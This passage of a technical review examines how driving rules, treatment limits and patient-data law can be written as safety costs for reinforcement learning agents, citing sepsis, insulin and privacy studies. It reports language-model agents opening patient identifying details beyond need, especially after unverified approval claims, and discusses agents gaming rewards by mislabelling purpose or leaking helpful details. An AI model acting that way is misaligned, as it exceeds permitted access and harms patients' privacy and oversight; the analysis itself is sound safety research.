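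LSRE produces a score that is positive for safe situations and negative for violations, so a designer could use it as a cost with a threshold of zero. LSRE's errors would then become errors in the rule. It missed 5.6% of unsafe frames in familiar settings. In 30 minutes of ordinary driving, it raised a false alarm on 0.98% of frames, or about 176 frames at ten frames per second. Without a filter that ignores brief fluctuations in the score, the false alarm rate was 8.29%.

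An agent trained against this score would also tend to drift towards situations that the classifier wrongly scores as safe, because it could break the rule there without penalty. A test set of ordinary driving would contain few of these situations, so a designer would have to measure the classifier's accuracy again on the trained agent's own driving.

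## Writing treatment limits as a cost

Treatment limits look easier to encode than traffic law because many of them, such as a cap of 10 milligrams an hour, are already a number with a unit and don't need a court to interpret them. Making an agent obey them at every step is harder. A car has to obey a stop line at a fixed place, but a patient's condition changes continuously, and the records from which the agent learns contain only what clinicians happened to measure and do.

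### Learning to treat sepsis from records

Sepsis is a severe infection that makes organs fail. Besides antibiotics, doctors give intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. The right doses vary from patient to patient. In 2018, Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, an agent that learned from intensive-care records to recommend fluid and vasopressor doses. According to *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (2024), they described each patient by 48 features, divided each stay into four-hour windows and grouped the doses into 25 choices.

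Russell Jeter and colleagues argued in 2019 that four-hour windows could miss rapid changes in a patient. Researchers who replicated the model found that its tendency to recommend high vasopressor doses might come from small samples. The model also predicted that some patients would leave intensive care within four hours of receiving a large dose. Most later work kept the four-hour window. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) lists 13 earlier papers on sepsis, ten of which use only four-hour steps.

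Sun and Tang trained their own recommenders on 18,377 stays, in which 5.9% of the patients died. The procedure is typical of the field:

1. Cut each stay into steps. For each step, record the patient's measurements, the total volume of fluid and the highest vasopressor dose.
2. Train a neural network to compress the patient's history so far into a state of 128 numbers.
3. Estimate from similar patients how likely clinicians were to choose each of 25 actions (five levels of fluid combined with five of vasopressor).
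4. Train the policy with a reward of 100 if the patient survives and 0 otherwise, ignoring any action that clinicians rarely chose in that state.
5. Use stays set aside from training to estimate how patients would have fared under the policy.

The filter in step 4 selects doses by how often clinicians gave them, so it allows an unsafe dose that was common and blocks a safe one that was rare. It therefore doesn't work as a safety mask, and a treatment limit has to come from another source.

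### Doses, combinations and sudden changes

Even a maximum dose, where the cost is simply the dose, can fail as a limit if the actions are too coarse. Sun and Tang use these vasopressor levels, in micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute:

| Level | Dose |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Below 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.08 to 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.20 to 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.45 or more |

Suppose a hospital sets the maximum dose at 1.0. Level 4 includes both 0.5, which is allowed, and 2.0, which is not. A mask must either remove the whole level, including the permitted doses between 0.45 and 1.0, or keep it and rely on someone else to choose the dose. The fluid levels count only total volume, so a litre and a half in four hours is the same action whether it is given evenly or within 30 minutes.

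For forbidden combinations, the cost can be the number of forbidden pairs among the drugs that would be active in the patient after the action, with a threshold of zero. Unlike a target interaction rate, this cost does not fall when the patient takes more harmless drugs. It counts all active drugs because some keep working long after the last dose. For example, patients usually have to wait two weeks after stopping an MAO inhibitor, an older type of antidepressant, before starting one of the common modern ones. A system that checks only today's prescriptions would miss this conflict, as would one without records of what other doctors prescribed.

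A cap on how fast a dose may change compares two consecutive doses:

c = |doseₜ − doseₜ₋₁| ≤ δ

where δ is the largest change allowed. For vasopressors, this limit protects the heart. *ICU-Sepsis* (2024), which presents a simulated sepsis task for testing algorithms, notes that abrupt changes can cause high blood pressure or an irregular heartbeat. It also warns that a policy based only on the patient's current state may make many of them. Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, had raised the same problem: sepsis agents recommended a vasopressor dose without regard to the one before it. A policy of this kind can jump from no drug to the highest level and back as the readings fluctuate, and no single dose need exceed the maximum.

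Jia and colleagues later classified sudden dose changes as a major clinical hazard and redesigned their model to reduce them. Two of them then worked with Komorowski and others on *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022), a safety case study of the AI Clinician.

To apply the cap, a designer has to add the previous dose to the state, much as a stop-sign rule needs a timer. The state has to include the actual dose because dose levels are too coarse. A rise from 0.21 to 0.44 more than doubles the dose but stays within level 3, while a rise from 0.19 to 0.21 changes the level.

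The cap can also conflict with the maximum dose. Suppose a patient is receiving 0.40, and the dose may fall by at most 0.05 an hour. The patient then develops an irregular heartbeat, and the doctor lowers the maximum to 0.20. For the next three hours, every possible dose breaks at least one of the two limits. Planning ahead would not have helped, because nobody expected the irregular heartbeat. The designer has to rank the limits, and the right ranking is a clinical judgement.

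### Insulin that is still working

Insulin needs a longer memory. An injection goes on lowering blood sugar for hours, so a second dose that would be safe alone can be dangerous on top of the first. The limit therefore applies to the amount still active:

active insulin = sum of (each past dose × the share of it still working)

largest dose now = max(0, cap − active insulin)

Suppose the effect of a dose declines evenly to zero over four hours, and active insulin is capped at 6 units. A patient who took 4 units an hour ago and 2 units three hours ago has 3 + 0.5 = 3.5 units active, so the largest permitted dose is 2.5. A fixed limit of 4 units per injection would have allowed another 4, bringing the total to 7.5. The calculation resembles the one for a lifetime dose limit, except that the permitted dose rises again as the insulin wears off.

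An agent can apply the limit only if its state includes the active amount. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, trained agents in a diabetes simulator that US regulators accept in place of animal tests. At each reading, the simulator supplies the patient's blood sugar, the insulin infusion rate, the time of day and any carbohydrate eaten since the last reading, but not the active insulin. Frost and colleagues therefore used a neural network with memory, which has to infer the active insulin from earlier readings. A designer who wants to guarantee the limit would do better to calculate the amount explicitly.

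### How long is a step?

All these limits depend on the length of a step. If a vasopressor dose may change by 0.1 per step, it can rise by 0.4 in four hours with hourly steps, but by only 0.1 with four-hour steps. Designers can avoid this by writing the cap per hour. Combining several hours of data into one step is a harder problem, because it can erase a violation. A blood sugar of 3.0 millimoles per litre is dangerously low, but if the next reading is 7.0, the average is a healthy 5.0 and a cost based on the average is zero.

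Frost and colleagues measured this kind of damage in the records of 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin infusions. They looked for abnormal readings that a nurse or doctor responded to, for example by raising the infusion after a high one. The median response time was 14 minutes for high blood sugar and 8 minutes for low, so the reading and the response usually fell within the same time step.

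The standard method matches each action with readings from the step before, so that the decision is not based on later readings. If a high blood sugar reading at 10:10 leads a nurse to raise the insulin at 10:24, the method with hourly steps pairs the increase with the readings from 9:00 to 10:00. The high reading then appears to result from the increase. This reversal of cause and effect occurred in over 70% of pairs, and wider steps made it worse. An agent trained on these pairs could learn that extra insulin raises blood sugar.

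Frost and colleagues tested how resampling data to regular intervals affects a policy, using 30 virtual patients. Decisions came at random intervals of between 10 minutes and two hours. They trained three algorithms on the original data and on resampled versions, then tested the resulting agents on simulated patients not used for training. Agents trained on four-hour steps all did worse than the policy that had generated the data, and up to 60% worse than agents trained on the original timings. The usual evaluation from past data, applied to the same resampled records, predicted results 1.5 to 3 times better than the agents achieved. The random intervals are unrealistic because clinicians act sooner when a patient deteriorates, and the size of the effect may differ on a real ward. But overestimating results is dangerous because it could make a harmful policy look ready for a trial.

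Sun and Tang compared time steps of one, two, four and eight hours on sepsis records. A policy's score is, in effect, the estimated percentage of patients who would survive, and the clinicians' score is 94.1. The table shows Sun and Tang's more stable set of policies, tested on records with one-hour steps. The effective sample size, explained below, is roughly the number of stays that substantially affect the estimate.

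| Policy's step | Estimated score | 95% confidence interval | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8 | 93.5–97.9 | 48 |
| 2 hours | 96.3 | 94.1–98.0 | 47 |
| 4 hours | 97.6 | 94.0–99.4 | 26 |
| 8 hours | 93.3 | 91.6–96.4 | 50 |

Sun and Tang conclude that one- and two-hour steps gave the best and most stable results overall, but their evidence is weak. The intervals overlap heavily, and on records with four-hour steps the one-hour and four-hour policies scored almost the same (94.87 and 94.92). Both comparisons also use past records cut into regular steps, the kind of evaluation that gave misleading results in the diabetes simulator. The trial by Frost and colleagues is better evidence against long steps because they could observe how the policies affected their virtual patients.

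### A broken rule or a sick patient

A recent benchmark shows how a safety cost for treatment looks in practice. Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *MedGym*, built 770 simulated sepsis patients, each fitted to one real patient's record. The agent sets oxygen, vasopressor and fluids, and the simulated patient changes continuously between decisions. The safety cost counts how many of three conditions hold:

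c = [vasopressor dose at or above a cap] + [lactate at or above 4.0 mmol/L] + [blood oxygen saturation at or below 88%]

Each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so the cost ranges from 0 to 3. Wang and colleagues treat lactate as the main criterion. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen, and high levels are associated with a higher risk of death.

Only the vasopressor term measures what the agent did, while the other two measure how ill the patient is. A patient who arrives with a lactate of 6 has a cost of at least 1 before any treatment starts, and correct treatment may take hours to bring the lactate down. If the cost had to be zero at every step, this patient's safe action set would be empty from the beginning. Because the terms have equal weights, an agent that exceeds the vasopressor cap in a stable patient also gets the same cost as one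 that correctly treats a patient with high lactate.

Lactate also comes from a laboratory test, which clinicians order far less often than they read a monitor. Wang and colleagues filled the gaps between tests with the last known value when they built their simulated patients. On a real ward, an agent would likewise have to judge safety from a result that might be hours old.

Lactate is still useful, because a policy that raises it is probably doing harm that a dose limit alone would not reveal. But it should be treated as an outcome, with a limit on its probability, rather than as a forbidden act. Kushwaha and colleagues likewise handle death and medical emergencies by limiting the probability of failure, not by setting limits for every step.

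The benchmark's results also show that an average over patients can hide differences between them. Wang and colleagues trained policies with a Lagrangian method and tested them on 70 simulated patients. They trained some policies on a model of the test patient, some on a group of similar patients and some on the whole population. The organ failure score is a standard measure on which lower is better.

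| Policy learned from | Timing of decisions | Organ failure | Time with lactate below 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same patient | Fixed | 6.4 | 97.5% |
| The same patient | Chosen by the agent | 6.2 | 96.0% |
| Similar patients | Fixed | 7.2 | 91.5% |
| Similar patients | Chosen by the agent | 7.2 | 88.4% |
| All patients | Fixed | 8.0 | 89.2% |
| All patients | Chosen by the agent | 7.5 | 89.4% |

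Nobody could use the first two policies on a new patient, because they require a model fitted to that patient's whole stay. Under the population policy with fixed timing, patients spent an average of 89.2% of the time below the line. Most patients were below it almost all the time, and roughly one in ten were almost always above it. We can infer this because the standard deviation across patients was 29 percentage points, close to the maximum of about 31 possible with that average.

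A second version of the benchmark, for patients with very low blood pressure, has a target zone of 65 to 80 mmHg, but its safety measure counts only time below 65. With fixed timing, the policy learned from similar patients averaged 81 mmHg, and its time above 80 did not affect its safety score.

### Staying within a limit between visits

A clinician cannot watch one patient continuously, so a limit that is met at each visit may be broken between visits. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper by most of the same team, addresses this by letting the agent choose both the treatment and the time of the next visit, with a fixed maximum number of visits. The limit must hold at every moment with high probability.

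Their method leaves room for whatever may happen before the next visit. At each visit, it requires

present level + largest plausible rise before the next visit ≤ limit

Suppose the limit on lactate is 8.5, the level is now 6, and it could rise by up to 0.5 an hour. The agent may then wait at most five hours before returning to the patient. If the level is 8, the agent must return within an hour.

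"Plausible" is defined here in terms of probability. If the whole course of treatment may break the limit with probability at most α, and there are at most K visits, each visit gets an allowance of α/(2K) for an unexpectedly large rise and another α/(2K) for failing the check itself. With α = 5% and eight visits, each allowance is about 0.3%, and by the union bound the total probability is at most 5%. The proof needs an upper bound on how fast the patient can deteriorate, which is hard to know for a patient with sepsis. In the experiments, the researchers replaced the calculated margin with a constant one because training was otherwise unstable, so the figures below are more a test of the general approach than of the theorem.

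They compared chosen times for eight visits with evenly spaced ones in a simulator of a single patient. The algorithms CPO and its variant PCPO have a safety constraint, while TRPO and SAC have none. The safety rates cover the period after a critical time, 20 hours in their charts, to give treatment a chance to work.

| Algorithm | Safe runs, even spacing | Safe runs, chosen times | Mean lactate, even spacing | Mean lactate, chosen times |
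|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.6% | 100% | 8.5 | 6.2 |
| PCPO | 4.6% | 99.6% | 7.9 | 5.8 |
| TRPO | 0.2% | 3.2% | 8.5 | 9.8 |
| SAC | 0.0% | 25.8% | 8.2 | 6.6 |

Choosing the time of visits helped greatly, but only together with a safety constraint. However, "safe" in this experiment meant keeping lactate within a limit of 8.5. The policy with a perfect record had an average lactate of 6.2, well above the 4.0 that MedGym counts as a violation. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that 8.5 is permissive, since doctors regard anything above 2 as abnormal. Designers can look up a legal speed limit, but they chose the lactate limits themselves, and the two papers chose very different values.

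### Few violations to learn from

An agent cannot test overdoses on patients, and patient records contain few overdoses because clinicians mostly avoid them. Methods that learn a cost from examples therefore have little to learn from. They may also miss dead ends, because a careful clinician steps in before harm occurs and the record shows only a state that was still safe.

Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, propose PROCO as a way round this. A language model reads a description of the task and its safety rule, then writes a cost function as code. The researchers instruct it to make the function stricter than the rule, so that states close to a violation also count as unsafe. If they have a few recorded violations (at most 100), the function must recognise every one. It must also flag some of the safe data, but not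 too much or too little. If the function fails, the language model receives the results and tries again.

A second model, trained on the safe records, then predicts what would follow from each action. PROCO runs the policy inside this model and keeps the simulated runs that end in a violation. The agent learns to recognise dead ends from these runs. On a set of simulated robot tasks with only safe training data, adding PROCO to existing algorithms improved their safety scores by more than 400%.

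Xue and colleagues did not test the method on patients, and two of its features fit medicine poorly. First, the method relies on a model trained only on safe runs. Such a model can predict a robot's collision fairly well, because a moving robot keeps moving, but it has much less basis for predicting the effect of a dose that no patient in the data received. Second, the strict cost function assumes that most of the data lie far from danger. Many intensive care patients are close to a violation when they arrive, so a wide margin could classify most patients there as unsafe.

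The shortage of violations matters mainly for limits on the patient's response, because researchers can write "dose above 10 milligrams" as a cost without any examples of overdoses.

### Judging a policy without using it

Testing has the same obstacle as training. Lu, Shahn and colleagues, in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, contrast medicine with games, where researchers can let the agent play. In a hospital, following an untested policy could be unsafe, so researchers have to estimate its results from patients whom clinicians treated differently.

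The usual method gives more weight to stays in which the clinicians acted as the policy would have. A stay's weight is the product, over all its steps, of

probability that the policy takes the recorded action / probability that clinicians take it

Sun and Tang give the policy's preferred action a probability of at least 0.9. Suppose clinicians choose between two treatments equally often. A stay's weight is then multiplied by 1.9 at each step where the clinicians' choice matches the policy's, and by 0.1 at each step where it doesn't. A stay with ten matching steps gets a weight of about 613, but only about 32 if one of the ten steps is a mismatch. Sun and Tang cap the largest weights, but a few stays still dominate the estimate, so the test set of about 2,750 stays has an effective sample size of about 48. Shorter steps make this worse because they give the policy and the clinicians more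 chances to disagree.

The method also cannot show whether a policy is better than existing practice or a flawed copy of it. *Beyond Prediction*, a survey of reinforcement learning in healthcare by Perera, Habib and colleagues (2025), raises this doubt about policies that outperform doctors only in retrospect. Sun and Tang's policies chose doses that differed substantially from the clinicians', which the researchers say may limit the policies' clinical use.

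Limits on acts are again easier to check. A hospital can run a finished policy over old records and count how often it recommends a dose above the maximum, a forbidden pair of treatments or a sudden change in dose. This count requires no weights and no guess about how the patient would have responded. But it covers only situations that arose under the clinicians' treatment, and the policy's own decisions could lead patients into others, so each recommendation still needs a hard check once the system is in use.

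### Trials on patients

Very few treatment policies have reached patients. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies, published between 2016 and 2026, that trained agents on past healthcare data. Forty-five tested their policies only on historical records and two used a simulator. Three included a prospective trial on people, and all three used reinforcement learning. Of the two from 2023, one adjusted insulin for people with type 2 diabetes and the other controlled electrical stimulation of the brain in Parkinson's disease. The third, a pilot published in February 2026, tested a digital therapy for incontinence after prostate surgery. None of the three treated sepsis, the subject of much of the research.

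Some prescribing is also being automated without learning doses from outcomes. In Utah's trial of automated prescription renewal, the system may renew only drugs on a fixed list. The list is a safe action set that a regulator can read in full, and it works as a mask whether or not the software used reinforcement learning. Renewal is a much narrower task than setting a vasopressor dose, because a clinician has already chosen the drug. Whether that drug still suits the patient depends on new symptoms, other prescriptions and test results, which the list does not include.

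## Writing patient-data rules as a cost

Rules about patient data can restrict what an agent reads, what it discloses and what it retains from its training. Reading and disclosing are decisions, so a designer can give each a cost and a threshold, as with a drug dose. A limit on retention, however, has to cover the whole training process, because no single step determines how much the finished model reveals about a patient whose record it learned from.

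### A cost for each disclosure

Most work on disclosure builds on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which defines privacy as information flowing in ways that suit the setting. A patient expects a doctor to tell a specialist about a heart condition, but not to tell the patient's employer. *Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth, Datta and colleagues, 2006) translated parts of the theory into logic. Whether a flow is appropriate depends on the sender, the recipient, the person concerned, the type of information and the principle behind the transfer, such as consent.

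Datta, Blocki and colleagues, in *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, give a simple rule of this kind, modelled on US health law. A hospital may send health information only if the recipient is the patient's doctor and the purpose is treatment, or if the patient has consented. A designer could turn this into a cost with a threshold of zero:

c(s, a) = number of health data fields in the message without a permission

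A field has a permission if the recipient is the patient's doctor and the purpose is treatment, or if the patient's current consent covers that field, recipient and purpose. The cost of a message that contains only a blood potassium level is calculated as follows.

| Recipient | Purpose | Consent | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient's cardiologist | Treatment | None | 0 |
| The patient's cardiologist | Recruiting for a drug trial | None | 1 |
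| A life insurer | Insurance application | Given | 0 |
| A life insurer | Insurance application | Given, then withdrawn | 1 |

The formula in Datta and colleagues' example would allow the disclosure in the last row, because it requires only that the patient consented at some earlier time. A designer who wants withdrawal of consent to prevent later disclosure has to write "consented, and has not withdrawn since".

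To compute this cost, the agent's state must contain:

- the type of information in each field, including any free text
- the recipient's current role, since last year's doctor may no longer be treating the patient
- the purpose of the task
- every consent and withdrawal, with its date

The purpose should come from whatever system assigned the task. In the top two rows of the table, the same number goes to the same person, and only the purpose makes one of them a violation. If the agent could declare its own purpose, it could learn to call everything treatment, because that brings the cost to zero.

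### What HIPAA and the GDPR require

HIPAA, the main US law on health privacy, has a "minimum necessary" standard. Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations* reproduces the wording as amended in January 2013. Hospitals and other covered organisations must make "reasonable efforts" to limit health information to the minimum needed for the purpose of a use, disclosure or request. As HHS's *Minimum Necessary Requirement* explains, organisations have to evaluate their practices and improve their safeguards against unnecessary access. (HHS is the US Department of Health and Human Services.)

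The minimum necessary standard exempts disclosures to a healthcare provider for treatment and a provider's requests for information for that purpose. It does not exempt using information for treatment, as HHS explains in its official answer to the question *Won't the HIPAA Privacy Rule's minimum necessary restrictions impede the delivery of quality health care?* An agent may therefore send an outside surgeon a patient's complete record before an operation, but the standard applies when the agent opens that record inside the hospital to calculate a dose.

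HIPAA does not require a hospital to judge every access separately. HHS describes the basic standard as making reasonable efforts to limit access to staff who need it for their roles. It lets organisations handle routine requests and disclosures under standard protocols, and requires individual review only for the others. A constraint that requires every read to be necessary is stricter than the HIPAA standard. *Accessed, never disclosed* (Lee, Banerjee and Lee, 2026) presents this constraint as a rule that a hospital may choose to impose on automated agents, not as a legal test.

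Article 5 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains two related principles. Purpose limitation requires organisations to collect personal data for specified purposes and not to process it later in ways incompatible with them. *Contextual Candour* (Srivastav, Pape et al., 2026) summarises the second, data minimisation, as limiting personal data to what is necessary for the purpose. Unlike HIPAA, Article 5 has no exemption for treatment, but it does treat later scientific research as compatible with the original purpose, subject to safeguards. This matters to anyone who wants to train an agent on old records.

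Several of these terms resist a formula. "Minimum necessary" is the hardest, because it depends on whether the agent could have done the task with less. A designer would have to replace such terms with something a computer can check:

| Legal term | Why it resists a formula | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum necessary | Depends on what the task could do without | A list of fields for each type of task |
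| For treatment | Depends on intention | The task that the hospital's system assigned |
| Incompatible purpose | Requires comparing two purposes | A list of approved further uses |
| Reasonable efforts | Depends on circumstances and cost | None for a single decision |

The substitutes create sharp boundaries, like the three seconds that stand in for "stopping" at a stop sign. A list of data for dose calculations would probably leave out the patient's address. Omitting it is right for nearly everyone, but wrong for a patient whose symptoms come from lead in the local water supply.

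### Privacy law as logic

DeYoung, Garg and colleagues (2010), in *Experiences in the Logical Specification of the HIPAA and GLBA Privacy Laws*, formalised all of HIPAA's operational requirements on transmitting information. The earlier logic of Barth and colleagues had covered only five HIPAA clauses as a proof of concept. DeYoung and colleagues wrote out 84, of which 58 permit disclosures, 7 restrict them and 19 are exceptions. A disclosure is lawful if it satisfies at least one permitting clause and every restricting clause:

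lawful = (P₁ or P₂ or …) and (N₁ and N₂ and …)

For example, one clause permits disclosures for treatment, but another requires the patient's authorisation for psychotherapy notes, with a few exceptions. Sending the notes to a new doctor satisfies the first clause but may still be unlawful. The cost is 0 if the whole formula is true and 1 otherwise.

HIPAA forbids disclosures unless a clause permits them, whereas GLBA, a US financial privacy law that the same team formalised, permits them unless a clause forbids them. If a designer leaves out one of HIPAA's permissions, the agent will be too cautious, but if the designer leaves out one of GLBA's restrictions, the agent may break the law.

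Some clauses impose duties that must be met later. A hospital may list a patient in a coma in its directory, but it must offer the chance to opt out once that is practical. When the hospital lists the patient, nobody can tell whether it will do so. Hospitals also have a fixed time, typically 30 days, to answer patients who ask to see their records, so an agent can break that rule by doing nothing. A designer can handle both rules by adding pending duties to the state and a cost for missing a deadline.

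Formalising HIPAA also exposed an ambiguity about purpose. The law lets a hospital give information to a public health authority to control a disease, but DeYoung and colleagues found nothing in it to settle whether the authority must limit its later uses to that purpose. A strict reading protects privacy better but can obstruct care. For example, if a doctor sends blood to a laboratory and forgets to allow billing as a purpose, the laboratory may not complete the analysis.

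Human judgement remained necessary for most clauses. Every HIPAA clause depends on what type of information a message contains, which software could not reliably extract from free text in 2010. Nearly all depend on someone's purpose or belief. For example, a hospital may tell the police about a death if it suspects a crime. DeYoung and colleagues estimated how much checking each disclosure would need:

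| Checking needed per disclosure | HIPAA clauses |
|---|---|
| None | 17 |
| A little, by a trained non-expert | 30 |
| Substantial, by a medical or legal expert | 37 |

Better design can move clauses into the first row. For example, if a hospital's information desk has access only to directory information and answers only directory enquiries, its purpose is always clear.

Datta and colleagues' auditing program classifies each condition as true, false or unknown. It checks as much of the policy as the records allow and returns the conditions that a person still has to judge. An ordinary cost function has no value for "unknown". If unknown counts as a violation, the agent can disclose almost nothing. If it counts as permitted, some violations will be found only in a later audit. DeYoung and colleagues recommend the second approach for hospitals, because waiting for a person to approve each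 access would delay care. When there is no hurry, an agent could do better by running the program before it acts and asking a clinician about whatever remains unknown.

Language models might make some of these judgements. *Context Reasoner* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model to decide whether cases were permitted, prohibited or outside the law's scope, first on worked examples and then by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for each correct verdict. Its accuracy on HIPAA cases rose from 86.04% before reinforcement learning to 88.37% after it. But there were only 211 HIPAA cases, and a fifth of them were used for testing, so the improvement amounts to one case. Only 19 of the 211 were prohibited, which would leave about four in the test, far too few to trust the model as a cost function.

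### Agents that read more than they need

An agent can also break a data rule without disclosing any data. Lee and colleagues tested this in 374,000 trials with five language models, nine clinical tasks and 100 made-up patient records. Each model could call a tool that returned the patient's identifying details, although some tasks needed only clinical information. The records contained unique markers, so the researchers could see whether anything the model read also appeared in its answer. The researchers also varied how strictly the instructions limited access and how the user phrased the request.

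Three of the models often opened identifying details they did not need. The table shows averages for the three strictest of the four access policies.

| Model | Trials with an unneeded read | Trials with an unneeded read and no trace in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.4% | 10.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 10.5% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 18.8% | 9.8% |

An auditor who saw only the answers would have missed the trials in the last column. The extra reading had no clear benefit, since answers were about as complete without it.

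The average also combines very different rates, depending on what the user said. Under these policies, the three models made an unneeded read in 0.3% to 1.3% of trials when the user only asked for the task, and in 43% to 76% when the user claimed, without evidence, that someone had approved the access. A cost function carries the same risk if an unverified statement can determine the purpose or consent it uses.

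GPT-5.5 made unneeded reads in 20.9% of trials under the weakest policy, 0.51% under the next and none under the two strictest. Claude Opus 4.8 never made one, but under one policy it skipped 15.4% of the reads that other tasks required. A test of a data rule therefore has to count both unneeded reads and skipped required ones. Lee and colleagues tested these two models with only one set of phrasings, so the comparison with the other three models is rough.

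They then placed a gate between DeepSeek's model and the tool to check whether each call was necessary before it ran. The gate did not see the patient's details. When DeepSeek's model acted as the gate, it let through 0.885% of the unneeded calls and blocked 1.253% of the needed ones. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the gate, the figures were 0% and 0.574%. A fixed rule based on the type of task made no errors, but only because the researchers had used the same labels to define which calls were necessary, and those labels are hard to write for a real ward.

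In *ToolPrivacyBench* (2026), agents doing office tasks over-disclosed most in support tickets, and more in comments and handover notes than in the original database records. Agents tend to repeat everything they have seen when they write a summary. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) tested models with 81 requests that would breach medical privacy, such as misdirected emails and social media posts. Telling the models to follow HIPAA and the GDPR reduced violations but did not eliminate them.

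### Keeping the data away from the agent

Access control, the traditional way to enforce a data rule, masks what an agent can read. If a dose-calculation agent has no tool that returns names and addresses, no prompt can make it reveal them. This guarantee does not depend on the agent's training, and there seems to be little reason to use anything weaker for information that a task never needs.

It works less well when the agent needs information that the recipient must not have. An agent that checks for drug interactions has to know that a patient takes HIV medication, but it should not mention this to a clerk who asks when the next appointment is. Srivastav and colleagues add that hospital documents mix sensitive and ordinary facts, so controlling access by whole document is too coarse, and splitting every document into separately protected pieces is impractical at scale.

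A filter on outgoing messages can close part of this gap. *ToolMinimize* (2026) rewrites the data an agent is about to send to another tool, removing what that tool does not need, much as a shield replaces a forbidden action with a nearby permitted one. On 307 calls from three language models, it reduced a measure of privacy cost by 81.2% to 92.0%, and the calls still worked. The method does not yet handle information that accumulates over several sessions.

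### Training models to withhold information

Researchers have also used reinforcement learning to teach language models what to leave out. Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, generated about 700 tasks, such as writing to a restaurant to book an event. Each came with some information that the task required and some that the model should withhold. The reward was

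R = share of required items included − share of restricted items included

with −1 for an answer in the wrong format. Suppose that a task has four required and four restricted items. An answer that includes all eight scores 0, and a perfect answer scores 1. An answer that leaks one restricted item scores 0.75, and so does an answer that leaks nothing but omits one required item. The reward thus treats revealing a diagnosis as no worse than forgetting a phone number.

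Training reduced leaks but did not eliminate them. For Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, the share of answers without any restricted item rose from 46.9% to 75.0%. Lan and colleagues also used PrivacyLens, a separate test in which an assistant with access to private files carries out tasks for a user. The same model leaked sensitive information in 50.3% of cases before training, 44.8% when instructed to consider whether each item was appropriate to share, and 33.7% after reinforcement learning. Penalizing leaks more heavily, by increasing the weight on restricted items sixteenfold relative to required ones, lowered the leak rate only from 38.5% to 32.3%.

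The reward also relied on matching keywords, so it could miss a paraphrase. Srivastav and colleagues instead use a second language model as a judge, which penalises exact, reworded and approximate disclosures. Their model reads the whole record and adjusts its answer to the reader's role. The clinical version has three roles (administrative, clinical support and medical staff) and six layers of information, from identification to the treatment plan. Across clinical and business records, 53% to 90% of the trained model's answers had an appropriate level of disclosure, compared with 7% to 51% for other methods.

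However, to keep training stable, the penalty counts only the most serious leaks in full and discounts the rest, a discount that doesn't exist in patient-data law. Once an answer contains several leaks, the penalty does less to discourage another.

### Harmless messages that identify a patient

A rule can also approve every message separately and still fail to protect the patient. Suppose a hospital's agent consults an outside specialist about one of 200,000 patients, and the hospital requires each message to fit at least ten of them. The agent sends three facts in separate messages. If the facts are statistically unrelated, the numbers are:

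| Message | Patients who fit this message | Patients who fit everything sent so far |
|---|---|---|
| Woman aged 47 | 1,250 | 1,250 |
| Arrived with a seizure | 1,000 | About 6 |
| Has lupus | 800 | Almost certainly 1 |

Every message passes the test easily, but together they identify the patient. The remedy is to add all earlier messages to the state and count the patients who fit the whole set:

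c(s, a) = 1 if fewer than 10 patients fit all messages so far and this one, otherwise 0

The second message now breaks the rule. The agent could instead write "neurological symptoms", which might fit one patient in 20 and leave about 62 candidates. Unlike active insulin, this exposure never wears off, because the agent cannot take a message back. Staying silent always satisfies the rule, but it may deprive the patient of useful advice. The count also leaves out anything the specialist learned elsewhere.

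Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PrivMeSA*, show the problem in real emergency-department records. Their local agent could consult more capable language models outside the hospital, which sometimes asked for further details. In one example, the facts from an ordinary agent's messages narrowed 205,504 patients to nine. The researchers then trained an agent with the reward

R = share of tasks correct + 0.5 × discretion + 0.4 × anonymity

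where discretion is the share of personal details that the agent withheld, and anonymity rises with the number of patients who fit everything it sent during the visit. They planted invented names, employers and addresses in the records to measure direct leaks.

With Gemma 4 12B as the local model, the trained agent sent a personal detail in 0.9% of cases. An attacker who linked each patient's visits could not narrow any patient to ten or fewer candidates, but could do so for 92% of patients under ordinary delegation. The trained agent was also 2.8 percentage points more accurate. The main tests covered 100 patients, so the true share of patients at risk could still be as high as 3.6%.

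These results are impressive, but the reward only penalizes disclosure and doesn't forbid it. If a record contains ten personal details, sending one lowers the reward by 0.05, while getting one more of three tasks right raises it by 0.33. The agent would therefore gain reward by leaking any detail that reliably improved an answer. It probably leaks so little because a patient's name and employer rarely help with a diagnosis.

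The PrivMeSA reward scores the complete set of messages at the end of a visit. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) comes closer to a limit at every step, though it too uses only a penalty. It trains research agents that search the web and penalizes them after each batch of queries. The penalty is the larger of how much the batch reveals alone and how much it adds to what earlier queries revealed.

No published work appears to apply an instantaneous constraint, as Wei and colleagues use the term, to patient data, which they mention only as a motivation. The gate that Lee and colleagues tested checks every call, but it sits outside the agent and involves no reinforcement learning. The proofs about learning under such constraints have therefore not been applied to the problems of purpose, consent and accumulated disclosure.

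### What a trained model retains

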